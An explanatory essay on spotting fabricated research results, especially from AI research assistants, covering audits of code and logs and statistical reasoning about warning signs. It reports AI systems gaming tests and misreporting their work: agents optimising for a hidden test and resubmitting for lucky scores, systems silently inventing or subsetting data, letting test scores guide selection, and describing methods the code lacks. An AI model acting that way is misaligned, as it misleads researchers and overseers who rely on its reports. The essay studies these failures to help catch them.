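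Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first missed the article's main error. His initial objection was that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. On 7 December, he added an update to *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) saying that he had found a more serious problem. His *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the proposed test checks whether a theory is local, roughly meaning that events at one point directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and that whether the theory is nonlinear does not affect the result. He discovered this by comparing the test with the correct criterion from the older work. The article had already passed peer review and a check by a second AI model.

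### Which signs recur?

The cases differ in what people compared the result with, and in how much they had to know to notice the problem:

| Case | What the result was compared with | Specialist knowledge needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Schön | Graphs in his other papers | Little |
| Stapel | Other rows in the same data | Little |
| LaCour | An existing survey and a new attempt | Some |
| Toner-Rodgers | Real companies and materials research | A lot |
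| Schwartz and Claude | Claude's notes and known limits of the theory | A lot |
| AI CUDA Engineer | A new run of the same code | Some |
| Cohen and Claude | The full distribution of the data | Some |
| Meiklejohn's program | New recordings | Some |
| Hsu and GPT-5 | An older criterion | A lot |

Copying is the most common sign. Schön reused noise, Stapel's data had repeated rows, and LaCour's ratings matched another survey. Claude took its central formula from another system, and some of Sakana's kernels took their answers from PyTorch. The graph in Toner-Rodgers's paper may be another example, though it only resembled the one in the drug study. In each case, the copied material looked realistic because it was real in its original source, so a reviewer who studied only the copy would have had little reason to doubt it.

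Simonsohn exposed the Sanna and Smeesters cases by testing for too little variation. That sign was less important here, but it helped to expose LaCour, and it resembles what Claude did to the uncertainty band. A related sign in the Stapel and Toner-Rodgers cases was a lack of failures or mixed results. People praised this for a long time before they became suspicious of it.

Disagreement between two attempts can also give a false result away, as it should have with Sakana's benchmark. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski demonstrates this in *The era of the statisticAIn?*. He gave Claude Code invented data on 100 people, in which every variable was random noise, and asked for interesting patterns. It reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons, Claude multiplied the p-value by roughly 25,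 the number of tests it had run, got 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

In a new session with the same data, Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. Multiplying by 25 gives 0.0025, so the question that discredited the first finding would probably not have discredited this one. But Claude had named a different pattern as the strongest in each session, which should make a supervisor suspicious of both. It had also supplied an explanation for each finding. Running an analysis twice takes little effort with an AI research assistant, although the assistant can make the same mistake both times.

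Specialist knowledge mattered most when a false result was consistent with everything else in the paper. Anyone patient enough to compare two graphs side by side could have caught Schön, but Schwartz had to know what the formula for the jets should describe. Such knowledge was not always enough. Palgrave and Oppenheim both knew their subjects well, but on first reading, Palgrave raised a smaller objection to the Toner-Rodgers paper than it deserved, and Oppenheim did the same with Hsu's article.

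Proving a fabrication usually took evidence beyond what had first raised suspicion. Schön's repeated noise was visible in print, but the Bell Labs committee also wanted his raw data. LaCour's critics contacted the survey company, Sakana's critics ran the kernels, and Meiklejohn needed recordings that the program had not used. In most of these cases, someone also had a practical reason to check further. Broockman and Kalla wanted to build on LaCour's study, and Schwartz was about to publish a paper under his own name. A peer reviewer with two hours for a manuscript has much less reason to do this work.

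Most of the AI cases were discovered within days or weeks, whereas Schön and Stapel published false results for years. This doesn't show that AI fabrications are easier to catch, because Schwartz, Cohen and Meiklejohn had direct access to the work in progress, and Sakana had released its code. If reviewers had only the finished paper, a false result from an AI research assistant could go undetected for as long as Stapel's did.

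### Cases that nobody caught

Caught cases are a poor guide to fabrication in general because some kinds are much easier to catch. Suppose that 20 of 100 fabricated papers contain copied data, and that readers catch half of those 20 but only one in 40 of the other 80. Copying would then appear in 10 of the 12 caught papers (83%), but in only 20% of all the fabricated ones.

Famous cases also can't provide a false-positive rate, because nobody lists the red flags in honest studies, many of which have a single young author, unusual access to a company's data or results that all point the same way.

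A false detail can get past someone who is looking for it. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked them all, but an editor questioned one that turned out not to exist. His team later searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. At the time of the search, 98.4% of the papers that contained one had not been corrected or retracted. A reference is much easier to check than an experimental result, since a reader only has to find out whether the cited work exists.

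Supervisors can also mistake a partly compromised project for a good one. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an experiment at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which several Claude agents competed to improve a score on a hidden test. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge first reported that the run had gone well. When the team later questioned copies of the agents about their work, it found that one had been optimising directly for the hidden test and another had submitted nearly identical versions more than ten times, hoping for a lucky score. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an impression of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for evidence that fits it.

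## What do code and logs show that the paper hides?

Most of the people who found a false result from an AI research assistant had access to its code or data as well as its write-up. Luo and colleagues measured how much this access helps by running the same check with and without the files on papers from two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They first gave the systems tasks designed to reveal four faults: choosing easy benchmarks (the datasets on which researchers compare methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and post-hoc selection.

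### A task that no model had seen

A language model may have memorised a published dataset, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each question shows a row of coloured shapes. The correct answer is "accept" only if the row satisfies every part of a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

For the leakage test, they supplied 20,000 rows for training, 5,000 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 10,000 for the final test. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all three sets or only in the validation and test sets. The highest possible score without leakage was therefore about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would point to leakage. Each system did the task 20 times.

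Luo and colleagues found no run in which a system had looked at the test labels. (Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk on the study, says that the systems did, but the paper reports no such case.) They found a different problem in seven of the 40 runs. The system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had invented:

| System | Highest honest score | Reported score | Data used |
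|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 66.00% | Invented |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.00% | A subset |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 80.30% | A subset or invented |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% (two runs) | A subset or invented |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 97.48% and 100% | A subset or invented |

Neither of the Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist's papers didn't either. The log of the run with the 66% score includes a reason for inventing the data, which was to speed up training or prototyping. Inventing data would have been reasonable in a trial run, but this result went into the paper.

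### What the scores alone give away

A reviewer who knew about the flipped labels would have rejected four of these seven scores immediately. With 10,000 test questions and a ceiling of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/10,000), or 0.46 percentage points, so 97.48% is about 60 standard errors above that ceiling. Most likely, the system's own data contained no wrong labels.

The score of 71% is harder to judge. On the full test set, which the system was supposed to use, it is 2.2 standard errors above the ceiling, and a perfect classifier would score that high by luck about once in 70 attempts. But if the subset had only 500 questions, the standard error would be about two points, and a perfect classifier would score 71% or more about a third of the time.

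Even on 10,000 questions, a score of 71% would justify only checking the code. If 20 perfect classifiers were each tested on a separately mislabelled test set, at least one would score at least 71% about a quarter of the time.

A reviewer could have found the substitutions behind the other two scores only in the files. The 80.30% score is less than one standard error above its ceiling, and the 66% score is below its ceiling, where a genuine result should be.

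### Choices that a paper does not explain

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues gave them a list of 20 datasets with meaningless names and the best previous score on each, and asked them to pick four. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, with higher previous scores on the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed every time. When the researchers removed the previous scores, it still picked the first four in 80% of runs.

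The scores had more effect on the AI Scientist v2's choices. When it could see them, it took 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty groups. Without them, the share was 18%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The finished paper would show four benchmarks and no sign of the 16 that the system had passed over.

The metric test used two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers could make either measure come out lower by mislabelling test rows of the kind it weighted more, which would give a dishonest system a reason to leave that measure out.

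Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended more on their order in the instructions than on the results. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was higher or lower than the colour measure. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes such as the F1 score or the training loss.

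In the runs where Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure, one of the two requested, its decision log shows that it made that choice while planning the project, before it had any results. The omission was still a fault, but the system was not hiding a result for the other measure, which is what a reviewer with only the paper might reasonably suspect.

### Swapping the test scores

In both systems, the step that selects which experiments to report has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues found a simple way to measure how much those scores influence the selection.

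They took five candidates from a project, ranked so that the best on training and validation data was also the best on the test. Then they made a copy of the set with only the test scores reversed. If five candidates had validation scores of 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 and test scores of 89, 84, 79, 74 and 69, for example, the one with 90 on validation would now have 69 on the test. A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate from both sets. Each system made 200 choices from each version:

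| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, and influenced The AI Scientist v2 far more. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates results in real papers, because in practice candidates seldom do so well on validation and so badly on the test.

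If five models are equally good and their test scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be 1.16 standard errors above their true accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, that is about half a point on a test of 10,000 questions and about 2.3 points on a test of 400. The inflated score would look normal in the paper, but a complete log would list the other four attempts.

### The same audit with and without the files

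Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help in detecting faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the fault was present. The model received either the paper and the original task description alone, or both of these with the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Sensitivity with logs and code | False-positive rate with logs and code |
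|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did no better than chance. With the files, it was right about three-quarters of the time, but most of its flags could still be wrong. If 20 of 100 papers had a given fault, the model would flag about 40 papers, and only 16 of them would have the fault. From the papers alone, it would flag about 45 and be right about nine, the same as if it chose papers at random.

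The way the researchers made the faulty examples may exaggerate the contrast. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers added these faults by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If the paper stayed the same, a judge who read only the paper had nothing to find. The planted leakage was also blatant, since the training data included the whole test set. The results for post-hoc selection are probably more realistic, because the systems did that on their own.

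The study did not test human reviewers, and it did not test logs and code separately. Its judge is also well out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models' sensitivity rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The 99% is for papers with a single error each, in a different field, but it suggests that a current model would do considerably better than 74% on Luo's test.

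Shah presented the research in May 2026 at the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said the faults took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". Neither that article nor Science Integrity Digest's *Reporting from the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity* (2026) gives newer audit figures.

### Human experts with the files

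The largest test of human reviewers with full access is the FARS evaluation by Tang and colleagues. Its volunteer reviewers looked for eight kinds of fault and recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 of 282 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%).

Many more reviews described a possible fault without calling it a violation. A language model sorted the reviewers' comments and found at least one of the eight faults in 124 reviews (44%):

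| Fault | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews with a formal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Empty or misleading language | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused citations | 16 | 13 |
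| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that reviewers nearly always treated fabricated results and invented methods as violations. The last column is only weak evidence for this, because a review with several faults counts as flagged in every row even if the reviewer objected to only one.

They also say that the audit reliably caught the most serious faults, and that checking the text alone would have missed them. The evaluation can't establish either claim, because no group of reviewers judged the same papers without the files, and nobody knew in advance which papers contained which faults. For the same reasons, it can't show how many faults the reviewers missed, how many sound papers they flagged, or how much the files helped. For instance, reviewers could have found contradictions between an abstract and a table without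 opening the logs.

Reviewers appear to have disagreed often. The 47 flagged reviews covered 39 papers, so at most eight papers had more than one flag. About two-thirds of all the reviewed papers had two or three reviewers. If that was also true of the flagged papers, at least 18 of them had a reviewer who had access to the same files and raised no formal objection. Some reviewers must have missed real problems or raised false alarms.

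Reviewers flagged a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, but in only 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. It could equally be that reviewers lowered a paper's rating after finding a violation, or looked less carefully at papers they liked.

### Why two checks of FARS disagree

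Chen and colleagues found fabrications in three of the 30 FARS papers they sampled, or 10%. Most of the gap between this and 27.9% probably comes from what each team counted. FABSCORE covers only numerical results and figures. A paper with an invented citation, a false claim of novelty and a badly biased comparison would pass if its numbers came from the code it describes.

The figures are much closer if we count only the human reviews that mention fabricated results. There are 16 of these among the flagged reviews, so they cover at most 16 of the 140 papers, or 11%. But FABSCORE also counts methods that differ from the code, which the FARS reviewers recorded separately. Adding those 20 reviews could raise the human figure to as much as 26%, depending on the overlap. The sample of 30 papers is also small enough that three out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%, so the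 two checks may not disagree.

### Running the code again

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five AI research systems each write 15 papers on the same five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. They then reran the submitted code on the official scoring program and searched academic databases for every reference. Language models judged whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether it matched the method in the paper.

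| System | Score confirmed | Code broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

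(The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

In four of the seven score checks that The AI Scientist v2 failed, the paper had reported a real score from a different experiment. One paper, for example, reported 25.39 from an ablation study, although the submitted code scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a score lower than the correct one, which looks more like a mix-up.

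In two other cases, the code tuned itself only if the computer had a certain setting, and that setting was different during the audit. One program scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without it, so the original number was probably real. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because they needed helper files that the system had not included.

A reported score can also be nearly right when the paper's description of the method is false. An AutoResearchClaw paper on transaction scheduling reported a score of 3,311, within about 3% of what the code achieved when rerun. The paper attributed this score to a fast approximate cost model that avoided running the full simulator, but the code contained no such model and ran the simulator at every step. A reviewer would have had to compare the method section with the code to notice.

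The most extreme number in the audit was a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had calculated an internal quantity and reported it as the benchmark score. The paper compared it with a baseline of about the same size and drew reasonable conclusions from the difference, so the paper was internally consistent.

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that came out best, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. They also adapted the four rival systems to problems they weren't designed for, and attribute most of the rule-breaking by The AI Scientist v2 to that mismatch.

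The automated judges were inconsistent too. Three papers, one each from AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne, raised their scores the same way, by rearranging table columns. Most of the judges flagged the AI-Researcher paper, but only two of five flagged DeepScientist's and one of five flagged ScientistOne's, so the table records one violation instead of three. People confirmed the failures the first three checks found, but nobody searched systematically for failures the checks had missed.

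### What this kind of review costs

Producing a paper is now much quicker than examining one. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) reports that an AI system can write a plausible new paper in about 30 minutes.

Tang and colleagues do not report how long the reviews took. At four hours each, which seems modest for reading a paper, its code and its logs, the 282 reviews would have taken 1,128 hours, compared with the 417 hours FARS needed to write all 166 papers. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers, mostly doctoral students, and a laboratory could not call on them every month.

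Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest price of using automated checks to find half of the errors in a paper fell about 90-fold in a year. But someone still has to verify the flags. At the 30% false-positive rate in Luo's audit, checking 166 sound papers for a single fault would produce about 50 false alarms.

An automated grader can also disagree with a human one even when both have the files. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, three people graded 396 attempts without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. Measured against their verdicts, the automated grader had an F1 score of 0.82. That could mean, for example, that it missed 18% of the successful reproductions and that 18% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Only one person graded each attempt, so some of the disagreements may have been human mistakes.

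### When the log is incomplete or wrong

A reviewer can find a discarded experiment only if the logs recorded it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may fail to detect misconduct that never appears in the logs. If an assistant trained several hundred models but saved the records of only twelve, the files would match a paper that reported twelve.

An assistant can also write a false record. FARS itself placed its code, logs and results in the public archive that the reviewers used. Some tasks in *SciIntegrity-Bench* require the assistant to send a request to a particular language model and save the reply. The grading rules count an invented or placeholder reply file as fabrication if the report claims that the request was real. A reviewer who only checked that the file existed would accept it.

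Reviewers need to read the project's files themselves because the assistant's explanation of them may be false. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports an incident in which Fable 5 made false statements, including one about the purpose of a script in the project folder.

Links between a paper and its logs help only if the links are correct. ScientistOne tags each number in a draft with the log line that supports it, and a program then checks the number against that line. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched (98.1%), and most of the mismatches were false alarms. But the program allows a difference of up to 5% of the value, so it would accept a reported accuracy of 83% when the log shows 80%, and three points can be the whole improvement that a machine learning paper claims.

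Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried a stricter approach after finding that most unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment. Their program certifies a number only if it can trace that number to the result the paper describes. It was rarely wrong when it certified a claim, but it failed to certify many sound ones, which a person would have to check.

Records that the assistant cannot edit would be more trustworthy than its own logs. In FARS, a separate platform assigns the processors and labels each job with its step in the plan. If a paper claimed twelve training runs but the platform had recorded only three jobs, a reviewer would have good reason to ask about the other nine, whatever the assistant's logs showed.

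### Should journals require the files?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper that an AI system produces. Most venues are far from requiring this. Of the 3,414 papers that *RECLAIM* collected from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, only 1,547 (45%) came with supplementary files. Some of the other papers may have code published elsewhere, and supplementary files may not include code.

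An AI research assistant can save its commands and their output automatically, as FARS did for 166 papers, whereas a human team may have to reconstruct months of informal notes. This weakens the usual objection that sharing code and logs makes extra work for authors. The burden on reviewers is a more serious objection, and attached files that nobody reads could give a paper undeserved credibility.

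Even so, files that reviewers ignore can be useful later. The committee investigating whether Schön fabricated results had little original data to examine. An archived log would let a later reader settle such a question without relying on the author's memory or goodwill.

The developers of these systems also assume that someone will check the work. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that current systems come with many warnings that human oversight is essential at every stage, NDTV reports. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team does not advocate publishing the system's output as it is. A co-author or reviewer who receives only the paper cannot provide either kind of oversight.

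However, requiring only the code would be too weak. The accepted Agents4Science submissions all came with code, yet FABSCORE could not settle two-thirds of their claims. It settled nearly all the claims from FARS, which preserved its logs and results as well as its code. To expose post-hoc selection, the archive must also include failed and abandoned runs, which authors have the least reason to keep.

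## Can a reviewer's suspicion be written as a rule?

Even with every file available, a reviewer has to decide which results to examine first and how seriously to take each warning sign. The usual statistical method is to weigh a sign by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it in a false result divided by the probability of seeing it in a sound one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a check flags 70% of false papers and 5% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.05, or 14. To find out what a flag means, the reviewer multiplies this by the prior odds, meaning the odds that a paper was false before anyone ran the check:

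odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

If 2% of papers are false, then in a batch of 1,000 the check would flag 14 of the 20 false papers and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so 22% of the flagged papers would be false. If 28% are false, it would flag 196 of the 280 false papers and 36 of the 720 sound ones, so 84% of the flagged papers would be false.

Both base rates are realistic. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct. Tang and colleagues' reviewers recorded integrity violations in 28% of the FARS papers. A reviewer who moves from one kind of work to the other should therefore interpret the same flag very differently.

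Passing the check is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or 0.32. It lowers a 2% probability that a paper is false to 0.6%, and a 28% probability to 11%.

### Why a small p-value is not enough

When 2% of papers are false, a paper that fails the check has a 78% chance of being sound, even though only 5% of sound papers fail. A reviewer who takes the 5% to be the chance that a flagged paper is sound commits the prosecutor's fallacy. Cuellar (2025) discusses how forensic experts can avoid this mistake in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*.

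According to *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024), a guideline for European forensic laboratories requires examiners to express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, not a p-value. If they cannot assign a ratio, they cannot evaluate the evidence. Few of the warning signs in AI-written research would meet that standard, because hardly anyone has measured how often each one occurs in both false and sound papers.

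The rows in the invented table of classifier accuracies vary far too little for independent test draws, so something is almost certainly wrong with the description. A p-value can support that conclusion without identifying the cause. If a repeated random seed and a fabricated table are equally likely to produce so little variation, the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, and the low variation gives no reason to prefer either.

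### A rule that could only incriminate

In *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, the statistician Chris Klaassen (2014) applies likelihood ratios to the work of Jens Förster, a social psychologist in whose studies the middle of three groups kept scoring halfway between the other two. Klaassen measures how far the middle average lies from the exact midpoint and compares two explanations, that the groups were independent or that their errors were linked in a way that pulled the averages toward a straight line. In one study the averages were 2.87, 3.83 and 4.79, so the middle one was exactly halfway.

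Klaassen's formula uses whichever strength of link best explains each result after the fact. Independence is one of the options, so the ratio can never fall below 1. He accepts that no result can count in an author's favour, on the grounds that very good science cannot compensate for bad science. He also allows the ratios from independent studies to be multiplied.

Together, these two choices are dangerous. If the true averages lie exactly on a line and the groups vary equally, an honest study will typically get a ratio of about 1.7. Multiplying the ratios from twelve such studies would give several hundred, so an honest paper would look more suspicious the more studies it included.

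Fixing the alternative in advance solves this problem. Suppose fabricated averages typically miss the midpoint by half as much as honest ones. If a result misses by z standard errors, the likelihood ratio is 2e^(−1.5z²). An exact hit gives a ratio of 2, which favours fabrication, while a miss of one standard error gives 0.45, which favours honesty. For the 12 Förster studies, the combined ratio is about 2,600. Klaassen's published values multiply to at least 87 million. Both figures treat the studies as independent and both favour fabrication, but the difference between them comes entirely from assumptions about how people fabricate data.

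Two of Förster's co-authors objected when the University of Amsterdam used the method to ask journals for retractions. In *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity*, Liberman and Denzler (2015) calculated that one of their papers, with 17 ratios, had a 40% chance of being classed as "inconclusive" even if nothing was wrong. They also tried the method on a failed replication by other researchers, with open data, and it would have been classed as inconclusive too. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the 40% follows from Klaassen's own formula. The investigators replied that they had relied on the ratios of individual studies, not on the product.

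### Combining signals without counting them twice

A reviewer can multiply likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent among false papers and also among sound ones. Suppose a second hypothetical check flags 60% of false papers and 15% of sound ones, for a ratio of 4. If the two checks are independent within both groups, a paper flagged by both has a combined ratio of 56 and, at a base rate of 2%, a 53% chance of being false.

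Suppose that both checks react to the same harmless habit, such as reusing a random seed. Half of the sound papers that fail the first check might then fail the second as well. If 60% of the false papers that fail the first check also fail the second, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. It raises the probability that the paper is false only from 22% to about 26%.

Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, show how large this effect can be. They simulated sets of 31 properly randomised medical trials with 17 baseline variables each, and tested whether the resulting p-values were spread evenly. When the variables were uncorrelated, the test wrongly rejected about 5% of the sets. At a correlation of 0.4 it rejected about 15%, and when the correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, it rejected 36%. With 60 variables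 per trial instead of 17, the last figure rose to 67%.

For AI-written papers, a simple precaution is to group the flags that one fault could produce and count each group once. For instance, a fixed random seed could explain both identical runs and tiny standard deviations, but not a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

### Which results to compare with

Genuine results on the same topic give the best estimate of a rule's false-positive rate. Klaassen used 21 studies from the social psychology literature. Three of them (14%) had a ratio of 2 or more, compared with all 12 of Förster's. In theory, about 25% of honest studies should reach 2 if their true averages lie exactly on a line. True averages seldom do, which probably explains why only 14% reached it.

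A sample of 21 is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 36%, but even at that rate, 12 out of 12 would happen by chance only about five times in a million. A more serious weakness is that the person who filed the complaint had collected the 21 studies, and everyone presumed that they were sound.

A threshold that seems strict in one collection of papers may flag many more in another. Klang and Olsson found that 26.2% of their trials had baseline groups that were either too similar or too different, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In an earlier survey of eight journals, John Carlisle found 15.6%.

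For AI research assistants, the comparison set should be AI-written results that someone has checked against the logs. Human-written papers would be a poor substitute, because a rule based on them might detect only that an AI wrote the paper, as TAB-AUDIT may have done.

### Which signals can become rules?

The signals covered so far differ in how much the reviewer has to bring to them:

| What the reviewer needs | Signals |
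|---|---|
| Only a calculation or a file search | Impossible means and accuracies, incorrect p-values, standard deviations that are too similar, numbers that differ from the results file |
| An expectation stated in advance | A score above the estimated ceiling, an effect much larger than in similar studies, too little variation between runs, no failed runs |
| Knowledge of the field | A metric that leaks the answer, a formula from the wrong physical system, a missing control, a laboratory that could not exist |

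Reviewers agree much more about matters of record than about judgements. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, had pairs of reviewers apply a checklist to 206 COVID-19 trials. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 on whether a journal had retracted the trial, but 0.12 on whether the results were plausible. The reviewers disagreed about plausibility in 49% of the trials that both had assessed.

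Less experienced reviewers doubted the results of 65 of 113 trials (58%), while reviewers with more experience of assessing medical evidence doubted 18 of 126 (14%). Nobody knew which trials were false, so the experienced reviewers may have been better judges or simply more trusting. Either way, "flag implausible results" is not yet a rule, because its false-positive rate depends on who applies it.

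### Writing down the expectation first

Before opening the file, a reviewer can turn some hunches into tests by writing down what a sound result should look like. For the classifier experiment, the supervisor could have written that no average should be much above 80%, because a fifth of the labels are wrong. With 400 fresh questions per run, the best and worst of three runs should usually differ by 0.6 to 7.4 points. The supervisor might also have guessed, from experience with similar classifiers, that doubling the data would add one to five points.

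The first two expectations come from arithmetic and the third from judgement, but the supervisor can test all three the same way. The invented table fails on the ceiling and on the variation between runs, and passes on the effect of doubling the data. Because the supervisor chose these tests in advance, nobody can object that they were picked to fit an oddity in the results. The ranges have to be narrow enough that a result can fall outside them, since nearly any result would fit an expected accuracy of "between 50% and 100%".

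Reviewers who write down the range they expect can later check how good their hunches are. Without that record, a well-calibrated reviewer and an overconfident one would feel equally sure of themselves. Suppose each gives a range that should contain 90% of sound results. Later checks show that 10% of sound results and 40% of false ones fall outside the well-calibrated reviewer's range, so a result outside it has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of being false. For the overconfident reviewer, the figures are 35% and 50%, and the ratio is only 1.4.

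The best available evidence that it helps to state expectations before seeing the data comes from a study of how people read graphs. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) showed people scatterplots on everyday subjects, such as how programmers' income relates to their free time. Some plots showed a misleading pattern that had arisen by chance. Before seeing the data, some participants drew the trend they expected and indicated how certain they were. They were 21% more likely to identify the true relationship than people who gave their view only afterwards, and made about 12% fewer false discoveries. In a second experiment, highlighting the uncertainty or the conflict with the participant's expectation brought no further benefit.

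The participants were members of the public looking at noisy samples, not scientists looking for fabricated results. The design also favoured prior expectations, since the questions drew on common knowledge and the researchers used typical beliefs from 40 other people to set up the true relationships. A written expectation could do harm when the truth is surprising. Koonchanok and colleagues mention the risk that people will cling to their first guess even when the data are good.

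The experts in SciPredict were far more accurate on the experiments they considered predictable, so a reviewer who writes down a range should also note how predictable they think the outcome is.

### Two checklists for medical trials

Medicine has gone furthest in turning suspicion into written questions. Alfirevic and Weeks (2024), in *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*, found 284 such questions in 41 publications and condensed them to 77.

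TRACT, the checklist by Mol and colleagues, has 19 items in seven groups. Several describe results that are too clean: no patients lost during a long trial, groups of exactly 50 or 100 after dropouts, near-perfect balance between groups, or similar standard deviations for completely different characteristics. The reviewer rates each item as no concern, some concerns or major concerns. If most items raise major concerns, Mol and colleagues recommend investigating further, preferably with the original patient data.

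The team developed TRACT from its experience assessing more than 300 trials, then asked a panel of doctors, editors and other specialists to try a draft on up to three articles each. The panel's answers agreed 65% of the time. Members agreed least on whether an effect was much larger than in other trials, mainly because some didn't know the field. Mol and colleagues say they have not validated the checklist, and they set no formal cut-off score.

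Users have therefore set their own rules. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* uses a threshold score of 8, which it describes as arbitrary. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a trial failed if it had a major concern in any one group of items. All 14 trials assessed this way failed, mostly over registration, sample size or a changed primary outcome. Those are real faults, but they are weak evidence that anyone invented the data.

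*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is newer and was developed more thoroughly. The team started with 76 candidate checks and tried them on trials from 50 systematic reviews. They then asked experts to rate each check's usefulness from 1 to 9, and 134 people completed the final round. A check went forward if at least 80% of them rated it 7 or higher. This left 29 checks, which were reduced to 21 over a series of meetings.

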